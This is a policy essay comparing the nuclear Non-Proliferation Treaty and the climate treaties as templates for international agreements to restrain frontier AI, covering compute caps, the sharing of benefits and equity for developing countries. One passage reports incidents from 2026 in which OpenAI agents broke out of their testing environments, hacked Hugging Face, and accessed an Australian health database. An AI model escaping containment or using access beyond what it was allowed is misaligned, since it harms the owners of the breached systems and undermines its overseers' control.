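# Nuclear non-proliferation and climate equity as templates for international bargains to restrain AI

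## What an AI restraint bargain asks of countries, and the two treaties it could copy

An AI restraint bargain is an international agreement in which states limit or forgo the most dangerous AI development in return for something. No such agreement is in force. The case for one rests mostly on timing. Companies keep building more capable general-purpose AI systems, and the most capable at any given time are called frontier AI. Some researchers think this work could lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. If it becomes possible to build such systems before anyone knows how to make them safe, governments may decide to halt or cap the work until safety research catches up.

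The obvious quantity to cap is compute, the processing power used to train or run an AI model, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a likely catastrophe, has drafted a treaty for the United States and China to sign first and other countries to join later. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts the ceiling on training at 10²⁴ FLOP and cites a 2025 estimate that developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount. The draft would also move any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, into monitored facilities. A well-funded university laboratory owns roughly that many, so the limit would affect even countries that are nowhere near the frontier of AI development.

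Countries that sign the same text may give up different things, which raises a question of fairness. Suppose one country is home to the leading AI companies and another has no frontier AI. The first gives up its next generation of models, but depending on the terms it may keep its existing models, engineers, data centres and income. The second gives up the industry it might have built, whatever the technology would have done for its hospitals and army, and the chance to avoid buying all of this from the first country. It also did little or nothing to create the danger. This arrangement is usually called grandfathering, which means letting those who already have something keep it while barring others from getting it.

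The second country still has a reason to sign, because a superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten it as much as anyone, but it can dispute the terms. An equity claim is a claim that others owe a country better terms for a stated reason, such as that they caused the problem, can afford more, or promised something earlier. Poorer countries often invoke the right to development, the claim that nobody may make them give up growth to solve a problem that others caused.

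Governments have bargained over sacrifices of this kind before, so negotiators need not start from nothing. A template is an existing treaty system whose structure of duties and rewards they could copy for a new agreement. The two candidates here are the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the family of climate treaties. How well either one carries over depends on what AI is like, and in particular on three features:

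- **Dual use.** The same chips and often the same model can serve medicine or an attack on a power grid.
- **Concentrated production.** Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, on machines that, according to MIRI, come exclusively from the Dutch firm ASML. This concentration is of less help with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.
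- **Catastrophic potential.** If MIRI is right that a superintelligence built anywhere could mean human extinction, a single violator endangers every country. Many people dispute the premise, but a demand for worldwide restraint depends on it or on something close to it.

### The nuclear treaty, clause by clause

The United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states, and most of its other clauses depend on that division. Article IX.3 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off, so no other state could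 qualify by testing a device. India, which exploded its first device in 1974, could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Changing the date would require an amendment, and under Article VIII no amendment passes without the votes of all the nuclear-weapon states in the treaty.

Articles I and II set out the central promises, one for each class of state. Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help or encourage any other state to get them. Under Article II, the remaining states promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them, or seek help in making them. Neither article requires the five to give up the weapons they hold.

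Article III adds inspection. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting that check whether anyone is diverting civilian technology to forbidden use. It negotiates the terms with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that monitors civilian nuclear activity. For a state that joins later, talks must start by the day it deposits its papers, and the agreement must take effect within eighteen months. The safeguards cover all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-making organisation Longview Philanthropy, explains in Asterisk that under a basic agreement the state itself declares which materials and facilities the inspectors will see. The five nuclear-weapon states have no matching duty to accept inspection. But they, like all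 other parties, may not sell nuclear material, or equipment designed specially for producing or processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. Article III's third paragraph requires inspectors to avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development.

Article IV sets out what the non-nuclear-weapon states get. Its first paragraph recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination. In the second, all parties undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information, and those able to do so must help develop peaceful uses elsewhere, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas. Together the two paragraphs provide peaceful-use access, meaning that states that forgo a technology's dangerous use have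 a right to its civilian benefits and receive help in obtaining them. The right holds only "in conformity with Articles I and II", so a state that breaks the weapons promise also loses its legal ground for the civilian programme.

Commentators mostly skip Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it is the part of the treaty that comes closest to setting prices. In the 1960s, some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. The parties agreed that non-nuclear-weapon states would receive any benefits of such explosions at the lowest possible charge, excluding research and development costs, which the states that had developed the technology would absorb.

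The other side of the bargain is in Article VI, which commits every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on measures to end the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline for disarmament and no number of warheads, and the Article III inspectors do not check compliance with it.

Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice and a statement of the events, but it decides for itself whether they qualify. This right matters for breakout, a quick move from permitted to forbidden use with lawfully acquired equipment and skills, because a country can build fuel plants under Article IV,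 accept every inspection, and then give notice. Article X also set the treaty's first term at 25 years. A note on the United Nations text records that when the term ran out, the parties decided on 11 May 1995 to continue the treaty indefinitely. Review conferences can be held every five years if a majority of parties wants them.

No article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets a penalty for breaking its obligations. Any consequences states have faced came from outside the treaty, such as the sanctions the United Nations authorised against Iraq, Iran and North Korea.

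### The climate texts

Climate negotiators faced a different starting point because every country emits greenhouse gases, and nobody could sensibly propose that poor countries stop using energy. The climate regime therefore gives every country a duty, and negotiators argue about how large each country's share should be.

The climate equity template is based on the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC; United Nations, 1992), which opened for signature in Rio de Janeiro in 1992 and took effect in 1994. Its preamble states that developed countries produced the largest share of past and current emissions, that emissions per person in developing countries were still relatively low, and that developing countries' share would grow as they met their social and development needs. On this basis, Article 3.1 says that parties should protect the climate on the basis of equity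 and according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and that developed countries should accordingly take the lead. This phrase, which lawyers shorten to CBDR-RC, means that all states share a duty but carry unequal burdens, according to their responsibility and capability.

The legal scholar Patricia Galvao Ferreira, in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities*, points out that no climate agreement has ever listed the benchmarks for deciding how unequal countries' obligations should be. Negotiators have used historic emissions, current emissions, total emissions, emissions per person, available money and technology, and stage of development. The choice matters because these benchmarks rank countries differently. A populous country with a low average income can rank near the top on total emissions and near the bottom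 on emissions per person. Galvao Ferreira finds firm agreement on only two expectations, that developed countries lead and that considerations of equity guide the division of effort. She calls the rest an open standard, which state practice, court rulings and further negotiation are still defining.

The Convention put the principle into rough administrative form through two lists. Annex I names the developed countries and the former communist countries that were then moving to market economies. Annex II is a shorter list of those that must also pay, and has comprised 23 states and the European Economic Community since Turkey was removed in 2002. Annex II parties must provide "new and additional" money under Article 4.3 to cover the full cost of developing countries' reporting and the agreed extra cost of their climate measures. They must also take all practicable steps under Article 4.5 to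 promote and finance access to clean technology.

Under Article 4.7 of the climate convention, how far developing countries carry out their commitments depends on how far developed countries deliver the finance and technology. The same sentence calls economic development and the ending of poverty the "first and overriding priorities" of developing countries. The NPT has no clause like this. As written, a non-nuclear-weapon state's promise under Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons stands whether or not disarmament talks make progress, and its right to civilian nuclear energy under Article IV depends on keeping that promise.

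The Framework Convention contained few hard numbers. The United Nations (1997) added them in the Kyoto Protocol, and only for the Annex I countries. Article 3.1 committed these countries to keep within emission allowances, with a view to cutting their combined emissions at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels in the years 2008 to 2012. Each country's allowance followed from a formula in Article 3.7:

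allowance for the period = assigned percentage × emissions in 1990 × 5 years

A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had an assigned percentage of 95 could emit 475 million tonnes over the five years. If it expected to emit more, it could buy unused allowance from another Annex I country, or pay for a project that reduced emissions in a developing country and count the reduction as its own. Article 10 restated duties that all parties had, such as keeping inventories of their emissions and running climate programmes, but expressly added no new commitments for countries outside Annex I. Article 11 renewed the promise by developed countries to help developing countries pay for these duties.

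Kyoto is also the only one of the four texts with something like a court. The United Nations' *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) provide for a committee with two branches of ten members each. The facilitative branch gives advice, and the enforcement branch decides whether an Annex I country has missed its target, misreported its emissions or lost the right to trade allowances. An enforcement decision needs majorities both of the members from Annex I countries and of the other members. A country that overshot its target would lose 1.3 times the excess from its allowance for the next period, so an overshoot of 10 million tonnes would reduce that allowance by 13 million. The enforcement branch has no mandate over the finance promised in Article 11. The legal status of the penalties was also left unresolved, because Article 18 of the Protocol allowed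 binding consequences only by formal amendment, and the 2005 text put the procedures in place by ordinary decision and left the amendment for a later meeting.

The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* of December 2015 drops the fixed lists for emission targets. Article 2.2 keeps differentiated responsibilities but adds the words "in the light of different national circumstances", and Article 4 lets each country decide what those circumstances imply. Every party, rich or poor, must prepare a national pledge, renew it every five years and make each one more ambitious than the last. The duty to carry out the pledge is weaker, requiring a party only to pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving it.

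The Paris Agreement still distinguishes between rich and poor countries through its choice of verbs. Article 4 says developed countries "should" continue to take the lead with absolute, economy-wide emissions cuts. It only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time, and it recognises that their emissions will take longer to peak. The wording on money is stronger. Article 9.1 says developed countries "shall" provide financial resources to developing countries, though it gives no sum, and Article 9.2 encourages others to contribute voluntarily. The preamble lists the right to development among the things parties should respect when they act on climate.

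As Galvao Ferreira notes, the Paris Agreement has no mechanism for reviewing whether an individual country's pledge is adequate or fair, only reporting rules and a collective stocktake every five years. Article 15 sets up a compliance committee that must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". After being bound by the agreement for three years, a country can withdraw on a year's notice and, unlike a state leaving the NPT, does not have to give a reason.

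### The four texts side by side

| Treaty | What it asks | Of whom | In return for | If one side defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | No nuclear weapons; safeguards on all civilian nuclear material | States that had not exploded a device before 1 January 1967 | Peaceful-use access; a promise of good-faith talks on disarmament | No penalty in the text for either side; a state that seeks or makes weapons loses the basis of its civilian right; exit on three months' notice |
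| UNFCCC (1992) | Climate measures and reporting from all; leadership and money from the rich | All parties, with heavier duties for Annexes I and II | Finance and technology for developing countries | If the money does not come, Article 4.7 anticipates that developing countries will do less |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Binding limits on emissions for 2008 to 2012 | Annex I countries only | Freedom to trade allowances and to count projects abroad | 1.3 times any excess comes off the next allowance; no enforcement of the finance promise |
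| Paris Agreement (2015) | A national pledge every five years, each stronger than the last | All parties, each setting its own level | Finance from developed countries, with no sum in the treaty text | A non-punitive committee; exit on a year's notice after three years |

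## The case for the nuclear template, in which restraint buys access

Supporters of the nuclear template think frontier AI shares the features of nuclear technology that made the NPT possible. It could do catastrophic harm, only a few countries can produce the inputs it needs, and its civilian uses are valuable enough that access to them could reward states that avoid the dangerous ones.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its title from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in which the United States offered to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy while guarding against the risks. O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, grants that AI is mostly a varied set of civilian technologies. But at the extremes, he writes, the stakes "might approach those of nuclear policy last century". He has in mind AI that helps someone engineer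 a pathogen and AI agents that people cannot control, both of which he treats as possibilities worth preparing for rather than established dangers.

In their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. They point out that governments already impose strict precautions, for example in the nuclear industry, against risks hundreds of times less likely.

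A bargain requires both a shared danger and a technology that not everyone can build. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that AI chips may be easier to control than nuclear material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, monitors goods with both civilian and military uses, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making an advanced AI chip have only one to three manufacturers. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the supply chain's value. Belfield adds that the controls would cover less than 1 per cent of high-end chips, so they would not affect phones and laptops. The controlled chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that stockpiled them and then broke its promises would fall behind.

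Belfield takes the reward from the IAEA's statute, which gives the agency the job of spreading the benefits of atomic energy while making sure that its help does not serve a military purpose. O'Keefe thinks the AI equivalent could be worth a great deal. In his view, AI tends towards winner-take-all outcomes, so the first countries to develop it may capture most of the gains and leave the others less able to catch up. A country facing that prospect has good reason to want a guaranteed share, and he thinks the leaders could offer one in exchange for its agreement to safety rules.

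### What three proposals ask and offer

O'Keefe's plan commits members to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and acting together to stop non-members from undercutting them. Belfield's version follows the nuclear institutions more closely. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check whether states meet them. Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would then export advanced chips in quantity only to states the agency had found compliant, much as NPT members may supply nuclear material only under safeguards. Scher and colleagues borrow the NPT's preamble and many of its methods, but their treaty aims to stop the advance of general-purpose AI altogether.

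The plans differ most over who has to hold back. Under Chips for Peace, the leading companies would keep building frontier AI, subject to common standards aimed at catastrophic risks. Models with no dangerous capabilities would not be covered. Belfield's agency would also promote and police frontier AI, but his agreement would bar members from using their chips for excessively risky training runs.

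MIRI's draft would stop the leaders too. Every party, including the United States and China, would promise neither to develop superintelligence nor to permit work that materially advances towards it. Developers would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site for training runs that stay below the draft's compute ceiling but pass a second, lower threshold. The parties would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, because it would let people build more capable models within the compute limit. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades.

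O'Keefe would give members the most in return, though he says nobody yet knows what an attractive and just arrangement would look like. Countries could choose among subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for their own experts, and cash. He wants the likely recipients to lead the drafting of these terms, partly because many people in poorer countries feel that earlier programmes, including the IAEA's, fell short. Belfield's main inducement is the right to import advanced chips. Members would also get shared research and help building skills and infrastructure through the agency.

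The MIRI draft mostly offers its parties permission. Only they could own or run AI chips in quantities that might matter, and only under supervision. They could keep running existing models and developing AI for particular jobs such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery. Data centres could stay in private hands. A party buying chips from another could presume that the treaty's technical body would approve. Buying the machines that make chips, however, would require agreement by the whole Executive Council, which starts with just the United States and China. The Council would weigh the risk that the buyer would later withdraw and keep the factory.

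These terms resemble the right to peaceful use in the NPT's Article IV more than the duty to help that accompanies it. The chip articles in MIRI's draft do not require any leading state to supply chips to a poorer one or to pay for the chips. But the Council's members would pay for the coalition's regular budget, so a small country could join without helping to pay for inspections.

All three plans would disadvantage countries that stay out. O'Keefe would have members deny them advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the trained parameters of dangerous models. He compares the early form of these controls to CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western countries coordinated limits on exports to the Communist bloc. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and denied the same resources. Belfield stresses that exclusion under his plan need not be permanent,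 since a state could regain access by meeting the standards. In 2024 he contrasted this with the American export controls then in force against China, which offered no way to regain access.

Under the MIRI draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips and chip-making machines to non-parties. Non-parties might still rent supervised chips over the internet, though Scher and colleagues would consider ending that access too. If a non-party worked towards superintelligence, members could move from diplomacy to sanctions and then to other means of disrupting the project. Members unwilling to take part would still be required not to obstruct those efforts.

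A country outside the MIRI treaty would therefore lose a benefit and also face the threat of interference from members. Part of what Scher and colleagues call a positive incentive is freedom from that interference. The text of the NPT contained no comparable threat to a non-nuclear country deciding whether to join in 1968.

### Whether anyone has to disarm

The AI proposals copy the NPT's peaceful-use access and do much less with its promise of disarmament talks.

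None of O'Keefe's three commitments requires the leaders to give up a capability they already have. The closest they come is requiring the leaders to follow the same safety standards as everyone else. Belfield's core terms for the Secure Chips Agreement do not include a promise to disarm either. He expects critics to object, as they do to the NPT, that the agreement draws an unfair line between states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. He says the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large chip buyers, might resent the limits.

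There is a realist argument for leaving disarmament out. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, considers the related problem of how to limit lethal autonomous weapons. He doubts that powerful states would give these weapons up, or accept inspections invasive enough to prove they had. So he suggests authorising a few states to develop them. Those states would help enforce the rules on everyone else in order to protect their special position. States that abstain would get security guarantees, as some have under the nuclear regime. His general rule is that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". If he is right, a bargain that demands little of the leading states is more likely to be reached, though it is less fair.

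MIRI's draft breaks that rule, and Scher and colleagues explain why they think it can. The NPT was meant to contain a weapon that five states already had, whereas their treaty would ban superintelligence, which no country has built. The treaty therefore needs no category of lawful possessors and no later promise that the possessors will disarm. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. They admit the match is imperfect, because the protocol does not try to stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident.

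The early ban also makes the treaty more demanding. Nuclear negotiators could draw the line at an exploded device, but nobody knows how much further AI can advance before it becomes uncontrollable, so the draft also covers work leading up to superintelligence. Its members also have less room for failure. The NPT has survived nuclear tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea, but the MIRI treaty could not survive a single superintelligence built outside it, an event that Scher and colleagues compare to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

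The draft still contains some grandfathering. Owners of models already trained above the compute limit could keep using them but could retrain them only within a tighter limit. The two leading powers would also hold vetoes over the technical body.

### Why a leader might pay in knowledge

A government considering signing any of these agreements would want to know whether the other side will keep its word once the restraint has begun, because no world court could force a leading AI power to go on sharing benefits. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses a formal model to examine when such a bargain could enforce itself. Its central idea is that a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. That idea also appears in the public abstract, but the full text is a July 2022 draft that Stafford and Trager label preliminary, so its details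 may change.

In the model, two states compete to reach transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes their strategic position and ends the race. One state starts some number of discoveries ahead, and this lead is the gap. Each period then runs as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1 unit.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident with a new system, with probability φ. Each failure costs both states λ, whoever caused it.
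3. Each discovery that moves the frontier forward has probability θ of being the breakthrough. Nobody knows in advance which one it will be.
4. If the breakthrough has not come, the more advanced state decides how many of its existing discoveries to share.

During the race, an ordinary discovery gives the leader α per period if only the leader has it, and gives each side α/2 if both have it. Sharing a discovery therefore shifts α/2 per period from the leader to the laggard. The winner of the race receives τ in every later period, and the other side loses κ.

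Without a deal, the states race. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, even a state with almost no chance of winning keeps racing. Otherwise, a state drops out once it falls too far behind.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard starts research, both permanently go back to what they would do without a deal. While the deal lasts, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying to develop it. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader tries out new systems and the laggard receives ones already tested.

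The leader could instead pay the laggard in money, which may seem simpler. The numbers here are invented for illustration and do not come from Stafford and Trager. Suppose winning is worth 100 to either state and losing is worth nothing. If the laggard races, it spends 5 on research, and the race causes the leader 5 in extra accident losses. The laggard starts three discoveries behind, and the gap grows by one each year that it holds back without receiving technology.

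| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Value of racing to the laggard | Cost of a race to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 20 − 5 = 15 | 20 + 5 = 25 |
| 4 | 10% | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| 5 | 3% | 3 − 5 = −2 | None, because the laggard gives up |

A deal seems possible at a gap of three, because the laggard would want at least 15 to stay out of a race in which the leader would lose 25.

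Suppose the leader offers a lump sum of 20. If the laggard takes the money and stops, it ends up with 20. If it takes the money and races, it ends up with 35, so it would race. Because the leader can foresee this, it never makes the offer.

Now suppose the leader promises a payment at the end of every year in which the laggard holds back. Once the gap reaches five, the laggard would no longer race, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. When the gap is four, the laggard can foresee that if it holds back, the gap will be five by the time the payment is due and the leader will not pay. So it would race at four. The deal then fails at three as well, because by the time that year's payment is due the gap will be four, and the leader will know that the laggard is about to race whether or not it is paid. The leader would not pay, so the laggard races from the start. Paying at the beginning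 of the year does not help, since the laggard could take the money and race, as with the lump sum.

Compensating the laggard with knowledge changes this because the laggard does not fall further behind. Suppose that each older discovery the leader shares is worth 2 to the laggard, that the leader loses 1 from its reduced advantage, and that each new discovery has a one-in-ten chance of being the breakthrough. The arrangement then lasts about ten years on average. It is worth about 20 to the laggard, more than the 15 it could expect from racing, and the leader loses about 10. If the leader withheld a discovery, the gap would rise to four, where the laggard would still race, and the leader would lose 15. So the leader shares, the gap returns to three, and both states face the same choice the following year. The laggard's threat to resume the race is as credible in year eight as in year one,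 which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

In Stafford and Trager's model, payments break down but sharing survives when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably a long way off. Quick progress lets the laggard predict when its threat will expire. If progress is slow, the payments may continue for so long that the laggard is content to take them. In some cases both kinds of deal work, and in others only payments do.

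### The size of the gap

The model's most distinctive result, given in the public abstract, is that when technological leadership is highly rewarding, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. The draft limits this result to cases where ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable and fairly frequent, and each is unlikely to be the breakthrough.

The invented numbers show why both limits exist. If the laggard were only one discovery behind and had a 40 per cent chance of winning, racing would be worth 35 to it, so it would not stop in exchange for shared technology worth 20. If the laggard were ten discoveries behind but kept researching because ordinary discoveries paid for themselves, the leader would have only a 1 per cent chance of losing. It would expect the race to cost it 6, less than the 10 it would spend on sharing, so it would let the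 race happen. A country with no AI programme has even less to threaten the leader with.

In one case that Stafford and Trager computed, the deal works only when the gap is two. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more, the leader prefers not to share. When they reduce the harm from losing the race to a quarter of what it was, the deal doesn't work at any gap, because the leader no longer fears losing enough to share anything. Making a loss more harmful can therefore make this kind of bargain easier, contrary to what most people would expect. If ordinary discoveries are worth less, there is no longer an upper limit on the gap, since a distant laggard either accepts a deal or gives up without one.

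They also test what happens when one side cannot see what the other is doing. Sharing can still hold in some cases where the laggard could research in secret, for instance when failures are likely and would expose the laggard. It can also hold where the leader could hide its discoveries, if the leader hands something over on a fixed schedule. These results are useful for AI, where each side would doubt the other's honesty, but they come from varying one kind of secrecy at a time.

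Stafford and Trager read the NPT as an example of the same logic. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on transferring nuclear weapons. Many countries without such weapons objected that they were giving something up for nothing in return. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of these countries could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, negotiators added the guarantees on civilian technology, and the General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. On this account, the objectors were close enough to the bomb that the superpowers had reason to offer them concessions, and most were far enough away to accept.

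Stafford and Trager acknowledge that the historian Dane Swango disputes this account. Swango argues that the United States was not committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and was willing to share civilian technology with some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager answer that the promise of help was still essential in getting states to agree to renounce the weapons. Both positions can be right, because a promise can persuade states to sign even if the country making it has no firm plan to deliver. This suggests that the NPT is better evidence for how such a deal gets signed than for how it enforces itself.

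The model supports O'Keefe's and Belfield's plans better than it supports MIRI's, since only the laggard gives up the race and the leader carries on to the breakthrough alone. Stafford and Trager say that for the most dangerous technologies this may not go far enough, and a total ban on some research might be better for humanity. They leave out the disarmament side of the NPT and any limits on how the winner may use the technology.

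Even Chips for Peace fits the model poorly in one respect. The model's bargain holds because the laggard keeps the ability to race, but O'Keefe wants the opposite. He warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and take the shared chips and AI models with it, so he wants benefits that would survive a recipient's defection without making it more dangerous. The MIRI draft restricts chip-making machines for the same reason. But benefits that are safer for the leader to give leave the recipient less protected against losing them. A country that can only use a foreign AI model over the internet learns little about how to build one, and Stafford and Trager class this kind of access with money as an alternative to sharing knowledge. If the leader later withdrew access, the country would have less to threaten with than when it signed.

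### The Baruch Plan objection

The first attempt to trade nuclear restraint for access failed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the efforts between 1944 and 1951 to find a form of control that prevented destructive uses and an arms race while allowing countries to share the benefits. Bernard Baruch presented the best-known proposal to the United Nations on behalf of the United States in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity and inspect the rest, and no country could use its veto to shield a violator from punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

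The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. Under Baruch's sequence, it would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the United States still had the only atomic weapons. The Americans would also have kept their knowledge of how to build them, whatever happened later. Moscow saw this as a way to lock in American dominance. Chinese officials could make a similar objection to a plan that American authors designed around American control of chips.

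Defenders of the nuclear template reply that 1946 was too early. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and by 1968, when the NPT opened for signature, each superpower could destroy the other. Neither was asking its rival to accept a permanent disadvantage, and both had reason to fear further spread. Stafford and Trager's model could also explain the 1946 failure, though they do not apply it to this case. With enormous stakes and a bomb three years away, the Soviet Union was roughly in the position of a laggard too close to the leader to accept any offer.

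The dates are consistent with this reply but do not prove it, because the Baruch Plan and the NPT also had different terms. Trager notes that the Soviet Union would not accept strict monitoring and sanctions at the time of the Baruch Plan. The NPT did not require Moscow to accept them, since its inspections did not cover the superpowers' arsenals. Moscow may have signed in 1968 simply because the terms were easier.

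The arms treaties that followed support the reply better. Belfield recounts that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up earlier agreements, and that in the early 1970s the superpowers settled for limits each could check with its own satellites and intelligence. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed thirteen years of inspections at designated sites, and the START I treaty of 1991, which led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. So two rivals with comparable arsenals accepted on their own territory much of the scrutiny that the Soviet Union had refused in 1946, but only after four decades, by which time they had built tens of thousands of warheads.

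An AI treaty that had to wait for a balance of terror like the nuclear one would come too late for MIRI, because both sides would first have to build the superintelligence the treaty is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues think both powers are already vulnerable to a superintelligence, whichever of them builds it. That shared danger could replace the balance of terror only if both governments believed in it. They judged that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

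## The case for the climate template, in which all share the duty but not the burden equally

The case for the climate template is that a few rich countries and their companies build most frontier AI, while everyone would suffer if it went badly wrong. On this view, the builders should hold back first, pay other countries for what they forgo, and leave later starters room to develop.

AI development is very unevenly distributed. WAM's *Global AI market to hit $4.8 trillion by 2033* (2026), which summarises work by the UN's trade and development body UNCTAD, reports that around 100 firms and a small group of economies hold most AI research, patents and computing power. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, cites private AI investment in 2025 of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. It counts about 260 data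 centres in all of Africa, less than 6 per cent of the American total.

Other countries already bear some of the consequences. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts both incidents. Neither incident was catastrophic, but Australians had no say in how an American company contained its agents.

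Estimates of what later starters stand to lose vary enormously. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), cites a World Bank claim that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they quickly close gaps in power, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade, under the right circumstances. Compensating a poor country for staying out looks affordable if the IMF is right, but no plausible payment would be enough if the World Bank is.

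How much of this they would lose under a restraint treaty depends on what the treaty forbids. WAM reports UNCTAD's view that most developing countries can realistically enter the field by adapting existing or open-source models, not by building their own. A ban on new frontier training would leave that route open, but limits on chips might close it, since a country needs chips to run models as well as to train them. Ray (2021), in *Common but Different Futures*, a report for India's Observer Research Foundation, recalls a distinction from climate politics between the "survival emissions" of vulnerable communities and the "luxury emissions" of rich countries. An AI treaty that drew the same distinction would put protecting a diagnostic model for rural clinics ahead of protecting another attempt to build the world's most capable model.

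Restraining AI differs from cutting emissions in a way that affects compensation, because a poor country does not lose electricity when a rich one burns less coal. Poor countries use AI models made in rich ones, so if the leaders stop, everybody loses the better models they would have built. Even leaders who hold back first would therefore leave others worse off, and under the climate template they would owe compensation for it.

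### Climate devices rewritten for AI

Copying Kyoto's formula, which set limits as percentages of past emissions, would be a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading country used 1,000 units of compute for training last year and a later starter used 10. If negotiators cap the leader at 50 per cent of its past use and the later starter at 300 per cent, the leader may use 500 units a year and the later starter 30. The leader still gets almost 17 times as much, even though the percentages favour the later starter.

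A limit on total compute also restricts the wrong quantity. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so cutting total emissions reduces the harm. The danger from frontier AI depends much more on how capable the best model is than on total compute. Halving the leader's total might not make anyone safer, because the leader in the example could use all 500 units on a single training run.

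A ceiling on each training run fits the danger better, and a common ceiling can still affect countries differently. MIRI's draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. The leading developers have gone far past that and would have to stop such runs at once, while a country whose largest run so far used 10²² FLOP could still do one a hundred times larger. Negotiators could also place stricter duties on the leaders, such as opening their data centres to inspectors some years before anyone else, or shutting down the models they have already trained above the limit, which the MIRI draft would let them keep using.

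Poorer countries would also get more time, as under the Paris Agreement. An AI treaty could give them longer to register chips, pass laws and move computers into monitored buildings. But the ceiling itself should apply to every country at once. If the leading countries stopped there while another had ten more years to exceed it, that country could build the most dangerous model.

The leaders would have to pay, like the climate convention's Annex II countries. They might cover the costs of monitored data centres, staff to deal with inspectors, and rented computing power for a country that gives up its own. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) suggests an AI hub modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network. The hub would build skills, help with technology transfer and coordinate technical assistance. UNCTAD proposes it to spread AI, but a restraint treaty could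 use the same kind of hub to deliver the support the leaders owe.

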